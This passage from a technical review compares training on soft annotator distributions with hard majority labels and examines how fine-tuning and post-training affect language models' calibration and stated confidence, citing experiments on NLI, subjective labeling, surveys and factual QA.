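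| Annotators per item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

About 10 annotators were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, while entropy correlation needed 20 to 50. KL divergence depends mainly on the majority's share, which a few votes estimate fairly well. Entropy also depends on how the remaining votes split among the other labels, and small samples often miss a label that only a tenth of people would choose.

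The first row of samples may matter most in practice, because three annotators per item is a common number. Training on their labels did better on both measures than any amount of smoothing. The comparison somewhat overstates how well small panels do, because Kohli used all 100 annotators' labels on separate validation items to decide when to stop training. The experiment also held the number of items fixed. A team that can afford 6,500 labels could collect three for each of 2,179 items or one for each of 6,500, and these results don't show which is better.

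Adding a small constant to each class's vote count makes small panels more useful. If five annotators split 3–2–0, adding a third of a vote to each class changes the soft label from 0.60, 0.40 and 0 to about 0.56, 0.39 and 0.06, so the model no longer learns that the third class is impossible. With ten annotators, this adjustment brought the KL divergence to 0.137, almost equal to the 0.136 with 100 annotators in the same set of runs. Entropy correlation was still lower, at 0.617 compared with 0.640 for 100 annotators.

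Other methods of combining votes can remove the disagreement between annotators. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard method from 1979, assumes that each item has one true class and estimates how reliable each annotator is. Kohli applied it to the safety ratings in DICES-350, where it gave one class a probability above 99% for 98% of the conversations. Training on these probabilities would be almost the same as training on hard labels.

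### Softer labels or better labels

Training on annotator distributions predates these language experiments. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10H, once with the original hard labels and once with the distribution of labels from about 51 people per image. With soft labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other images from the same source. It rose from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set chosen to be less like the training images, which included ibexes under "deer" and zebras under "horse". Confidence improved more than accuracy, with cross-entropy against the correct labels falling by 29% on the images from the same source and by 38% on the less similar set. The soft-label models were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

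In those comparisons, asking 51 people about an image produced a soft label but could also correct a wrong hard label. Some of the gain in accuracy could have come from these corrections. Singh and colleagues avoided this problem, as did Kohli, because their hard labels were the majority votes of the same annotators who produced the soft labels.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (May 2026) measures the two effects separately. The researchers asked 480 people to judge images of digits. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Half of the experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other half used synthetic images that blend two digits and were labeled by a model. The majority label from people's answers differed from the original label for about 3% of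 the MNIST images and 33% of the synthetic ones.

The researchers then trained each of three small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels, and on the new soft labels. The table shows how much accuracy changed at each step, in percentage points, as a range over the three networks. All accuracies are measured against the new majority labels.

| Test images | From original to new majority labels | From new majority to soft labels |
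|---|---|---|
| MNIST, annotators unanimous | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Synthetic, annotators unanimous | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Synthetic, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Where the original labels were bad and people agreed on the right answer, correcting the labels produced most of the gain. On images people disagreed about, soft labels usually improved results more than the correction did. They changed the model's probabilities much more than its answers. For the best of the three networks, replacing the new majority labels with soft labels reduced the KL divergence on these contested images from 1.661 to 0.669 on MNIST and from 0.905 to 0.479 on the synthetic digits. On unanimous images it hardly changed. So, at least for digits, six careful annotators per image were enough to make the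 model less certain where people disagreed.

Hard labels can produce the same result if they preserve the disagreement over the course of training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10H with one hard label per image, redrawn from the annotators' labels for that image before each pass through the data. An image that split annotators 60–40 between cat and dog was labeled a cat in about 60% of the passes. The table compares this with other targets. The entropy correlation here uses ranks, so the values are not directly comparable with Kohli's.

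| Training labels | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.575 | 0.290 |
| Label smoothing | 0.473 | 0.212 |
| Soft label | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| Hard label redrawn before each pass | 0.352 | 0.395 |

Training on hard labels redrawn on every pass gave practically the same model as training on soft labels, as expected, because the average of the hard targets is the soft target. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh then kept each drawn label for longer. The cross-entropy against the annotators' distributions rose from 0.503 with a new label on every pass to 0.546, 0.605 and 0.669 when each label was kept for 5, 10 and 50 passes. Labels from the same people in the same proportions did more harm the longer the network had to fit each one, which supports the theoretical account of memorisation.

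In another control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image the annotator distribution of a different, randomly chosen image, and accuracy dropped to 12%. They conclude that each item has to keep its own distribution. The result is weak evidence for this because the shuffle also replaced the correct answers, so any classifier would have failed. A better test would keep each image's majority label and shuffle only how divided the annotators were.

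### Results on subjective tasks

Digits and photographs have a correct label, and sentence pairs arguably often do too. Judgments of offence, sexism or politeness are more subjective, and the results for them are more mixed.

Many such datasets ask for ratings on a scale instead of a choice between classes. *Reducing Supervision Uncertainty Induces Model Miscalibration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines the effect of averaging these ratings or reducing them to "yes" or "no" before training. Across several subjective tasks, models trained on the full distribution of ratings were better calibrated and closer to human judgments, with similar or better predictive performance. They also had much less need for correction after training. The paper argues that the training target itself causes miscalibration, in addition to the causes that earlier work found in network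 design and optimisation.

In an example from *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), five people rate an item 1, 1, 0, 1 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. The average is 1, and the distribution is 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 would also average 1, so the average doesn't show that one person strongly disagrees with the rest. Ordinary cross-entropy would distinguish these two cases but ignore the order of the scale. The paper therefore converts the scale into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rating is above 0 and whether it is above 1. The targets are 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 for the first set of ratings and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 for the second.

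The largest improvement on a subjective task comes from Kohli's experiment with DICES-990, a dataset in which at least 58 people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. With soft labels from 58 people per conversation, entropy correlation rose from 0.440 to 0.771 and KL divergence fell from 0.323 to 0.054. Kohli did not test label smoothing on these data, so it is unclear how much of the fall in KL divergence required real annotators.

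Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) found much less benefit from soft labels based on three annotators in *What Majority Labels Hide*, a study of sexism. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged the comments in that dialect. They then fine-tuned two Arabic encoders on hard and on soft labels. The choice of label made no clear difference to how well the encoders predicted the majority view. With soft labels, the mean absolute distance between the encoders' predictions and the annotators' vote shares fell only slightly on average, from 0.254 to 0.243.

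That average combines improvement on contested comments, where soft labels brought the model closer to the annotators in seven of eight combinations of encoder and test set, with decline on unanimous comments, where they moved it further away in six. Label smoothing has the same effect, so the encoders may have learned mainly to be less certain about everything. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked this by measuring how often a contested comment got a more uncertain prediction than a unanimous one. This happened 58% to 65% of the time with hard labels and 60% to 66% with soft labels, compared with 50% by chance. A model that only counted words reached 59% to 60%.

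Three votes are also a poor test of whether a comment is contested. If every possible split of opinion were equally common, even a model that predicted each split exactly would score only 75% on this measure, because the three annotators would agree by chance on many divisive comments. The maximum score for these comments is probably higher, since annotators were unanimous on about 69% of them, but it is well below 100%. The result shows that a developer with three annotators per item should not expect the model to identify contested items reliably, but it doesn't show that soft labels fail on subjective tasks.

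*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) also reports little benefit from soft labels on HateXplain, a dataset of posts labeled hateful, offensive or normal. On disputed posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive, the soft-label model scored 0.605 and the hard-label model 0.595, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 70% of each model's predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label. This is to be expected, because soft labels can make a model less certain of the majority view but don't train it to choose a different answer.

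### Whether the comparison is fair

Soft-label models do best on measures that compare them with annotator distributions, the kind of data they trained on. KL divergence is the most direct case, since Kohli's soft-label models minimised it during training. Scoring well on new items is still an achievement, because the model has to predict distributions it has never seen. That is the right ability to test if the annotator distribution is the right standard, but someone who thinks the majority label is the truth would not accept the scores as evidence that soft labels are better.

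A narrower worry is that the models learn the habits of particular annotators. To test this, Kohli trained on 80 of the 100 labels for each item and tested against the other 20. Soft labels still gave the highest entropy correlation, at 0.577, compared with 0.425 for hard labels and 0.417 for the best smoothing. All three correlations are lower than before, at least partly because 20 votes measure disagreement less precisely than 100.

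This reply is weaker than it sounds because ChaosNLI records how many people chose each label but not who they were. Kohli therefore couldn't split the data by annotator, and someone whose vote counted toward the test on one pair may have helped to train the model on another. The annotators also all came from the same pool of crowd workers and followed the same instructions. A stronger test would be to train a model on labels from one population and evaluate it on labels from another, for example American and Indian raters in DICES.

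It is also unclear how far these results apply to the language models now in wide use. Singh and colleagues trained only a small classifier, and Kohli's two models were encoders, which do not write text. Comparing their results on ChaosNLI suggests that the model can matter more than the labels. Kohli's hard-label DeBERTa had an entropy correlation of 0.487, well above the 0.284 that Singh and colleagues got from soft labels with frozen embeddings. The two experiments used different test items, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. A much larger model may benefit less from soft labels because it already predicts better where people disagree, or it may benefit more because it memorises hard labels more easily.

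## Transfer tests: what fine-tuned language models carry to a new subjective task

Nearly all the comparisons of hard and soft labels trained and tested models on items from the same dataset. A platform that tunes a model on one dataset will often use it on different material. *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, points out that datasets differ in how researchers sampled the posts and defined the label, so new data can change what the label means as well as the text. A model that predicts disagreement well on one dataset may have learned why people disagree, or only patterns specific to that dataset.

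In a transfer test, researchers fine-tune a model on one task and test it on another without further training. Lu and colleagues did this with subjective tasks. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-3 and Llama 3.1 to detect sarcasm in replies, offensiveness in posts, and positive or negative sentiment in short texts. Three to six annotators had labeled each item.

### How DPUA trains a model to state its confidence

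In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to output only the majority label. Lu and colleagues compared this with their own method, Disagreement Perception and Uncertainty Alignment (DPUA), in which the model outputs a label, a short rationale and a confidence score between 0.5 and 1. The rationale justifies the label and mentions why readers might disagree. The datasets contain no such rationales, so GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, wrote them after seeing the majority label and the annotators' split.

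The first phase is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example outputs. DPUA weights the parts of each output by C, the share of annotators who chose the majority label. With the settings in the paper, the loss is

loss = (C − 0.4) × label loss + 0.1 × (1.1 − C) × rationale loss + confidence loss

For the post about the mayor, which 60% of annotators called offensive, the label has a weight of 0.2 and the rationale 0.05. For a unanimous post, the weights are 0.6 and 0.01. Posts that annotators agree on therefore influence the model's labels more, and contested posts influence its explanations more.

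The second phase is reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for each post, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. GPT-4o-mini grades each rationale by comparing it with GPT-4o's version, and this grade is part of the reward. The discussion of possible disagreement counts for 71% of the grade on the mayor post, but only 14% on a unanimous one.

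The rest is the calibration reward. With two classes, it simplifies to

calibration reward = 1 − |q − p|

where p is the share of annotators who chose "offensive" and q is the probability of "offensive" that the model's answer implies. An answer of "normal" with a confidence of 0.95 implies a q of 0.05. The table gives the reward for several answers about the mayor post, where p is 0.6.

| Answer and confidence | Implied probability of "offensive" | Calibration reward |
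|---|---|---|
| "Offensive", 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| "Normal", 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| "Offensive", 0.75 (Qwen-3 after DPUA) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| "Offensive", 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| "Normal", 0.95 (Qwen-3 before tuning) | 0.05 | 0.45 |

This reward, unlike one based on the label alone, is highest when the stated confidence equals the share of annotators who chose the label, so overconfidence lowers it even when the label is right. But a wrong label given with low confidence gets a slightly higher reward than the right label given with a confidence of 0.75, so the rest of the training has to keep the labels accurate.

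The reward also encourages overconfidence when panels are small. If 90% of readers share a view, five randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous 59% of the time. The model can't predict which posts will get a unanimous panel, and its average reward is 0.90 if it states 100% but only 0.88 if it states the correct 90%. Squaring the gap would remove the incentive to overstate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds such a squared penalty, the Brier score, to the reward for correct answers. On questions with checkable answers, this improved calibration on both the kinds of data used in training and new kinds, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

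### Results on the task used for training

The table gives the mean absolute distance between the models' implied probabilities and the annotators' shares when training and test items came from the same task. The third results column shows an intermediate method that used the same labels, rationales and confidence scores as DPUA, but not its weighting or second phase.

| Model and task | Untuned | Majority labels only | Rationales and confidence added | DPUA |
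|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, sarcasm | 0.423 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Qwen-3, sentiment | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
| Qwen-3, offensiveness | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3.1, sarcasm | 0.394 | 0.313 | 0.134 | 0.126 |
| Llama 3.1, sentiment | 0.221 | 0.188 | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.1, offensiveness | 0.316 | 0.240 | 0.193 | 0.169 |

The paper's main table probably contains copying errors, because two pairs of offensiveness scores repeat to four decimal places in rows for different models. The distances given above are not among the repeated scores.

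Tuning on majority labels reduced the distance in five of the six cases. This may not contradict the idea that such labels cause false certainty, because the distance also depends on how often the model picks the right label. Suppose a model always states a confidence of 0.95, and 76% of annotators, the average for the sarcasm data, choose the majority label on every item. Tuning raised Qwen-3's accuracy on sarcasm from 48.5% to 84.4%. That change alone would cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.27, nearly as large a fall as the one Lu and colleagues measured. Their plots show that many of the implied probabilities were still near 0 or 1 after this tuning.

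DPUA moved more of the probabilities toward the middle. Besides the mayor post, Lu and colleagues give two examples with 60% agreement. The first is the reply "HELLOOOOO STEVE!" to a plain "hi!", which annotators could take as mockery or as playful excitement. Qwen-3's stated confidence on this example was 0.88 before tuning and 0.64 after DPUA. On the second example, it fell from 0.85 to 0.66.

Averaged over the three tasks, the intermediate method achieved 84% of DPUA's improvement over majority labels for Qwen-3 and 88% for Llama 3.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from training the models on rationales and a confidence score, and the rest from the weighting and the rewards.

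In addition to entropy correlation, Lu and colleagues report the correlation between the probability a model gives a label, such as "sarcastic", and the share of annotators who chose that label. A model can raise this correlation by labeling more items correctly. If all six possible splits of five votes were equally common, a model that always assigned the majority label a probability of 99% would have a correlation of 0.88. That is higher than any result in the study, so a high correlation does not prove that a model has avoided overconfidence.

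### Results on an unseen task

For the transfer tests, Lu and colleagues used only Qwen-3. The table compares the untuned model with versions tuned on a different task.

| Training task → test task | Accuracy: untuned | Majority labels | DPUA | Correlation: untuned | Majority labels | DPUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment → sarcasm | 48.5% | 50.6% | 56.3% | 0.344 | 0.308 | 0.356 |
| Offensiveness → sarcasm | 48.5% | 70.1% | 74.9% | 0.344 | 0.308 | 0.348 |
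| Sentiment → offensiveness | 67.5% | 68.0% | 71.1% | 0.577 | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Sarcasm → offensiveness | 67.5% | 73.7% | 76.4% | 0.577 | 0.521 | 0.532 |

Majority-label tuning raised accuracy but lowered the correlation in all four transfers. A developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that the tuning helped. DPUA produced higher accuracy in every transfer, and its correlation exceeded the untuned model's in three.

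Models tuned on the sarcasm or offensiveness data may have gained accuracy on the other task simply by learning to answer "no" more often. About 75% of the sarcasm items are labeled "normal", so a model that called everything normal would match the best transfer result on that task. In the offensiveness data, 69% of posts are labeled non-offensive. The results fit this explanation. Tuning on the majority labels of these two datasets raised accuracy on the other one by 22 and 6 percentage points, while tuning on the sentiment labels, which are evenly balanced, raised accuracy by only 2 points on sarcasm and less than 1 on offensiveness.

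Answering "no" more often would also reduce the average distance from the annotators' shares. After majority-label tuning, that distance fell in three of the four transfers, although the correlation got worse. The correlation is the better measure here because it depends on whether the model gives higher probabilities to items that more people call sarcastic or offensive.

The differences in correlation are small, though. By a rough calculation, a correlation from the 672 sarcasm test items has a standard error of about 0.03. The two drops on sarcasm are about that size, and DPUA's gains over the untuned model there, 0.012 and 0.004, are much smaller. The offensiveness test has 3,057 items and a standard error of about 0.01, so the drop from 0.577 to 0.521 is harder to attribute to chance. DPUA also scored below the untuned model in that transfer. Its advantage over majority-label tuning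 is more consistent, but was at most about half as large on a new task as on the training task.

Even a reliable difference would not show that the annotators' distributions caused it. DPUA also used GPT-4o's explanations, which may have taught Qwen-3 something about irony and insult that the labels did not contain. The intermediate method partly controls for this because it used the same explanations. Its correlation was above the untuned model's in only one of the four transfers, so the explanations and confidence scores together were not enough to raise it consistently. But DPUA's second phase added grades from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that learned the annotators' shares without explanations.

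The majority-label models had also learned to produce only a label, but the test required them to state a confidence as well. Some of the drop in their correlation could reflect a lack of practice with that format. The correlation also depends on which label the model chooses, so the drop could come from worse labels on particular items, even with higher accuracy overall. Entropy correlation would help separate these explanations.

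All three tasks also have only two classes, so the study did not test whether a model can match human opinion when there are more than two labels. The results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that majority-label tuning can improve accuracy on a new subjective task without improving the match with human opinion, and that DPUA reduces this problem by an uncertain amount.

### Survey questions

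Opinion surveys allow a cleaner test of the training target, since many people answer each question and no written explanations are needed. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. Each prompt named a group, such as people who live in the South, and the researchers used the model's probabilities for the answer letters as its estimate of the group's opinions.

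They then tested it on Pew surveys with other questions, some on new topics, and on the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers, where lower is better.

| Training target | Other Pew surveys | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most common answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 100 single answers per question, in the observed proportions | 0.107 | 0.123 |
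| Full distribution | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| For comparison: equal probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| For comparison: sampling error among respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On the other Pew surveys, training on the most common answer gave only 15% of the improvement that training on full distributions gave, and on the General Social Survey it gave 33%. Training on single answers in the right proportions worked almost as well as full distributions, which agrees with the theory that hard labels do little harm if they preserve the disagreement. The advantage of preserving disagreement also carried over to the General Social Survey, whose questions come from another institution.

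Here, tuning on hard majority labels did not make the model worse than no tuning. However, the untuned model was hardly better than assigning equal probabilities to every answer, so it had little ability to lose. Qwen-3 started with some ability to track people's judgments of sarcasm and offence, and majority-label tuning seemed to damage that ability.

The starting model mattered more on the less familiar survey, the General Social Survey. When Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on full distributions, it scored 0.109 on the other Pew surveys, nearly the same as the pretrained version. On the General Social Survey it scored 0.148, worse than the pretrained version's 0.121.

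These distances don't show how much of the benefit came from flatter probabilities and how much from knowledge of particular questions. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) compared fine-tuning with temperature scaling on a similar set of Pew questions. The untuned 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an average distance of 0.22. Using one temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and fine-tuning on distributions reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions. Rescaling therefore accounted for over half of the gain, much as label smoothing did in Kohli's experiments on sentence pairs. For the rest, the model had to predict how opinions on new questions would differ.

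How well such predictions carry over depends on what is new. Suh and colleagues' model closed 47% of the gap between the untuned model and sampling error for groups in its training data, and 43% for groups it had not seen. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) found that tuned models did slightly worse on unseen questions than on unseen countries. Jo found that transfer between topics depended on how closely they were related. Questions about politics, for example, were related to questions about trust in institutions. A model tuned on distributions of answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so training a model to match human answers on one task can unexpectedly make it worse at others.

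### Training on many tasks at once

Training on a wide range of tasks is a more promising way to get general improvement. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks in which several answers are possible, including opinion surveys, individual preferences and random draws. Each training sequence describes a task, then gives a series of examples with answers. The targets are individual answers, not soft labels, but the model sees each series only once, so it has little opportunity to memorise the answers.

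Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on data from separate sources. They measured how far the models' probabilities were from the target distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In 21 comparisons with the pretrained models, the tuned models were closer to the target in 10, about equal in 10 and worse in 1. Pretrained models are hard to beat on this measure because pretraining already rewards accurate next-token probabilities.

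A further comparison comes closer to the difference between single answers and varied ones. The table gives the average divergence across models and tasks.

| Training data | Divergence |
|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 0.083 |
| 3,900 series from tasks that test capability or knowledge | 0.111 |
| 3,900 series from tasks with varied answers | 0.086 |
| 38,800 series from tasks with varied answers | 0.069 |

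Training on the capability tasks made the models worse at matching distributions on unseen tasks, although the format was the same. Training on an equal amount of varied data changed their performance little, and only the larger collection improved it. The two kinds of data also differ in subject matter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having one right answer. The results do suggest that a developer can't expect much general benefit from a few thousand examples, roughly the size of each dataset Lu and colleagues used.

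### What a trained confidence score follows

Experiments on factual questions may explain the weak transfer. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering. The researchers read it from the model's internal state through a small added component instead of asking the model to state a number.

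They compared the predictions with two properties of the model's answers. Accuracy is the probability the model gives the correct option. Consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are on any one option:

consistency = 1 − entropy / ln(number of options)

If a model assigns 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others, including the right one, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88. A useful confidence score would be very low on this question, but one that followed consistency would be high.

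After training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics the models had not trained on. For questions close to the training data, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy than with consistency. In arithmetic, where the training and test categories were similar, one model's predictions had correlations of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On new medical topics, its predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions for which it consistently chose a wrong answer.

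Yax and colleagues then tested every trained model on all five versions of their datasets. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic questions but consistency on science and medicine. For models trained on science or medicine, confidence followed consistency everywhere. The further a question was from the training data, the more confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. This suggests that the models had learned how well they perform on familiar kinds of question, and otherwise relied on how consistent their own answers were.

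Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence also helps less in new domains. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini to report confidence that matched its accuracy on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by an average of 0.57 on new questions from those domains but by only 0.03 on three unfamiliar benchmarks, partly because the model was better calibrated on those before training. ECE fell on medical and legal questions but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

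Models trained to state their confidence as a number did not reliably get better at saying which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and the reverse was also true. Training on both reduced ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks by a further 0.04. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to confidence generally worsened the Brier score of models' stated confidence on TruthfulQA, and that standard supervised fine-tuning had an especially large effect.

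A model's consistency can differ from human agreement on a subjective task as much as it differs from accuracy on a factual one. A model with sharpened probabilities may answer "offensive" almost every time it sees a post that two in five readers would call harmless. If its confidence follows its own consistency on unfamiliar material, it will also be highly confident about that post. Yax and colleagues tested only questions with one right answer, so applying this to subjective tasks is an inference. Researchers could test it by checking whether the confidence of a model trained with DPUA follows agreement among the new task's annotators or only the model's own tendency to repeat an answer.

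## Tests on factual questions: how post-training changes confidence

Most of what we know about confidence in finished language models comes from questions with a checkable answer. For these questions, researchers don't have to choose between the majority label and the annotator distribution, so overconfidence has only one meaning. This makes factual questions useful for studying post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant and produces some false certainty that has nothing to do with annotators.

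### The same models before and after tuning

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six tuned open-weight models with their pretrained versions, known as base models. They used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the four answer letters. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in the chat format, which divides the text into user and assistant turns. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE).

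| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Tuning raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 71.8% but also raised ECE by 13 points. The chat format added about one point of accuracy and nearly 3 points of ECE. The total increase in ECE ranged from 5 points for the larger Llama to 36 for the smaller Gemma. The Gemma model was right on 58% of the questions, so an ECE of 0.42 is about what it would have scored if it had been certain of every answer. In all three families the larger model had the lower ECE after tuning, and the effect may be weaker still in the biggest commercial systems.

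*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted how often models were nearly certain and wrong, which an average gap doesn't show. It compared five pairs of base and tuned models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 factual questions that the models answered in their own words. Confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Wrong answers with at least 95% confidence became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. The largest increase was in Qwen3-8B, from 50 to 1,768.

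Part of that growth came from the tuned models giving many more answers at that level of confidence, including correct ones, so the error rate among those answers is easier to interpret. At a confidence of 95% or more, it should be no more than 5%. It was 3% to 4% in the base models and 11% to 26% in the tuned ones.

When Huang and colleagues gave three of the tuned models the plain prompts, 49%, 66% and 85% of the increase disappeared. These counts don't support their claim that most of the increase comes from changes in the models' weights and only a minor part from the chat format. In the MMLU tests, by contrast, the format accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in ECE. The different measures can explain some of this discrepancy, because a modest rise in confidence can push many answers over a 95% threshold while changing the average gap only slightly.

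Asking the question again usually doesn't expose these errors. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to each question that a tuned model had got wrong with near certainty, and in 68% of cases the model kept producing the same false name. They also tested a confidence score based on how much repeated answers differ in meaning. A right answer had a better score than a wrong one 78% of the time in base models but 51% of the time in tuned models, which is barely above chance.

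### Answers presented as the model's own

In the chat format, confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the tuned models a question with an answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 16 points when they read the confidence from the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the models chose from seven levels between "very low" and "very high". For GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

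The researchers put each of the four options into the conversation in turn, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and the model had usually not chosen the one it was rating. The extra confidence therefore came from the answer's position in the conversation, not from working the answer out. The wording may also have contributed a little, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Flattering the user would have had the opposite effect.

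Consistent ratings of four mutually exclusive options would add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198% to 315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% for those in the user's turn. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into a user message before asking about it, which lowered ECE by 10 to 26 points on average. Much of that gain may come from the ratings being lower, because they were too high almost everywhere. The paper's plots showed no clear separation between right and wrong answers.

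### One model, three kinds of training

Developers combine several methods in post-training, so comparing base and tuned models can't show which method raises confidence. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained the tuned version of Qwen3-4B in three ways, using the same data each time. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to reproduce correct answers. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one, without a separate reward model.

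The seven benchmarks covered reading, common sense, news topics, arithmetic and trivia. For tasks with fixed labels, the researchers used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence. For free-text answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". The table gives averages over all seven. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

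| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly with both because accuracy rose while confidence stayed extreme. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning as its last stage, so its confidence had little room to rise. The experiment is therefore better evidence that supervised fine-tuning can undo extreme confidence than that reinforcement learning causes it.

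Xie and colleagues show the sharpening by sorting each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the least confident tenth of the reinforcement-learning model's answers had an average confidence of 97%, but only 60% were right. For the fine-tuned model, the figures were 61% and 58%. Sharpening can also make confidence far too low. On trivia questions, a middle group of the reinforcement-learning model's answers had an average confidence of 1%, but 44% were right.

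Such scores are of little use for deciding when a model should look something up. In one application, the model looked up documents only if its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the starting model. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

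### Why hard labels help here

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on hard labels. In Kohli's experiment on sentence pairs, hard labels produced the probabilities furthest from human opinion. The two results are compatible because on factual questions the label is the right answer.

Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 factual questions, and the option it rates most likely is correct on 60 of them. Training on the labels moves its probability for that option toward 60%, which matches its accuracy. The uncertainty here is the model's own, and the labels reflect it because 40 of them contradict the model's top choice. When annotators vote on posts that divide readers 60–40, however, the vote removes most of the readers' disagreement from the data before training starts.

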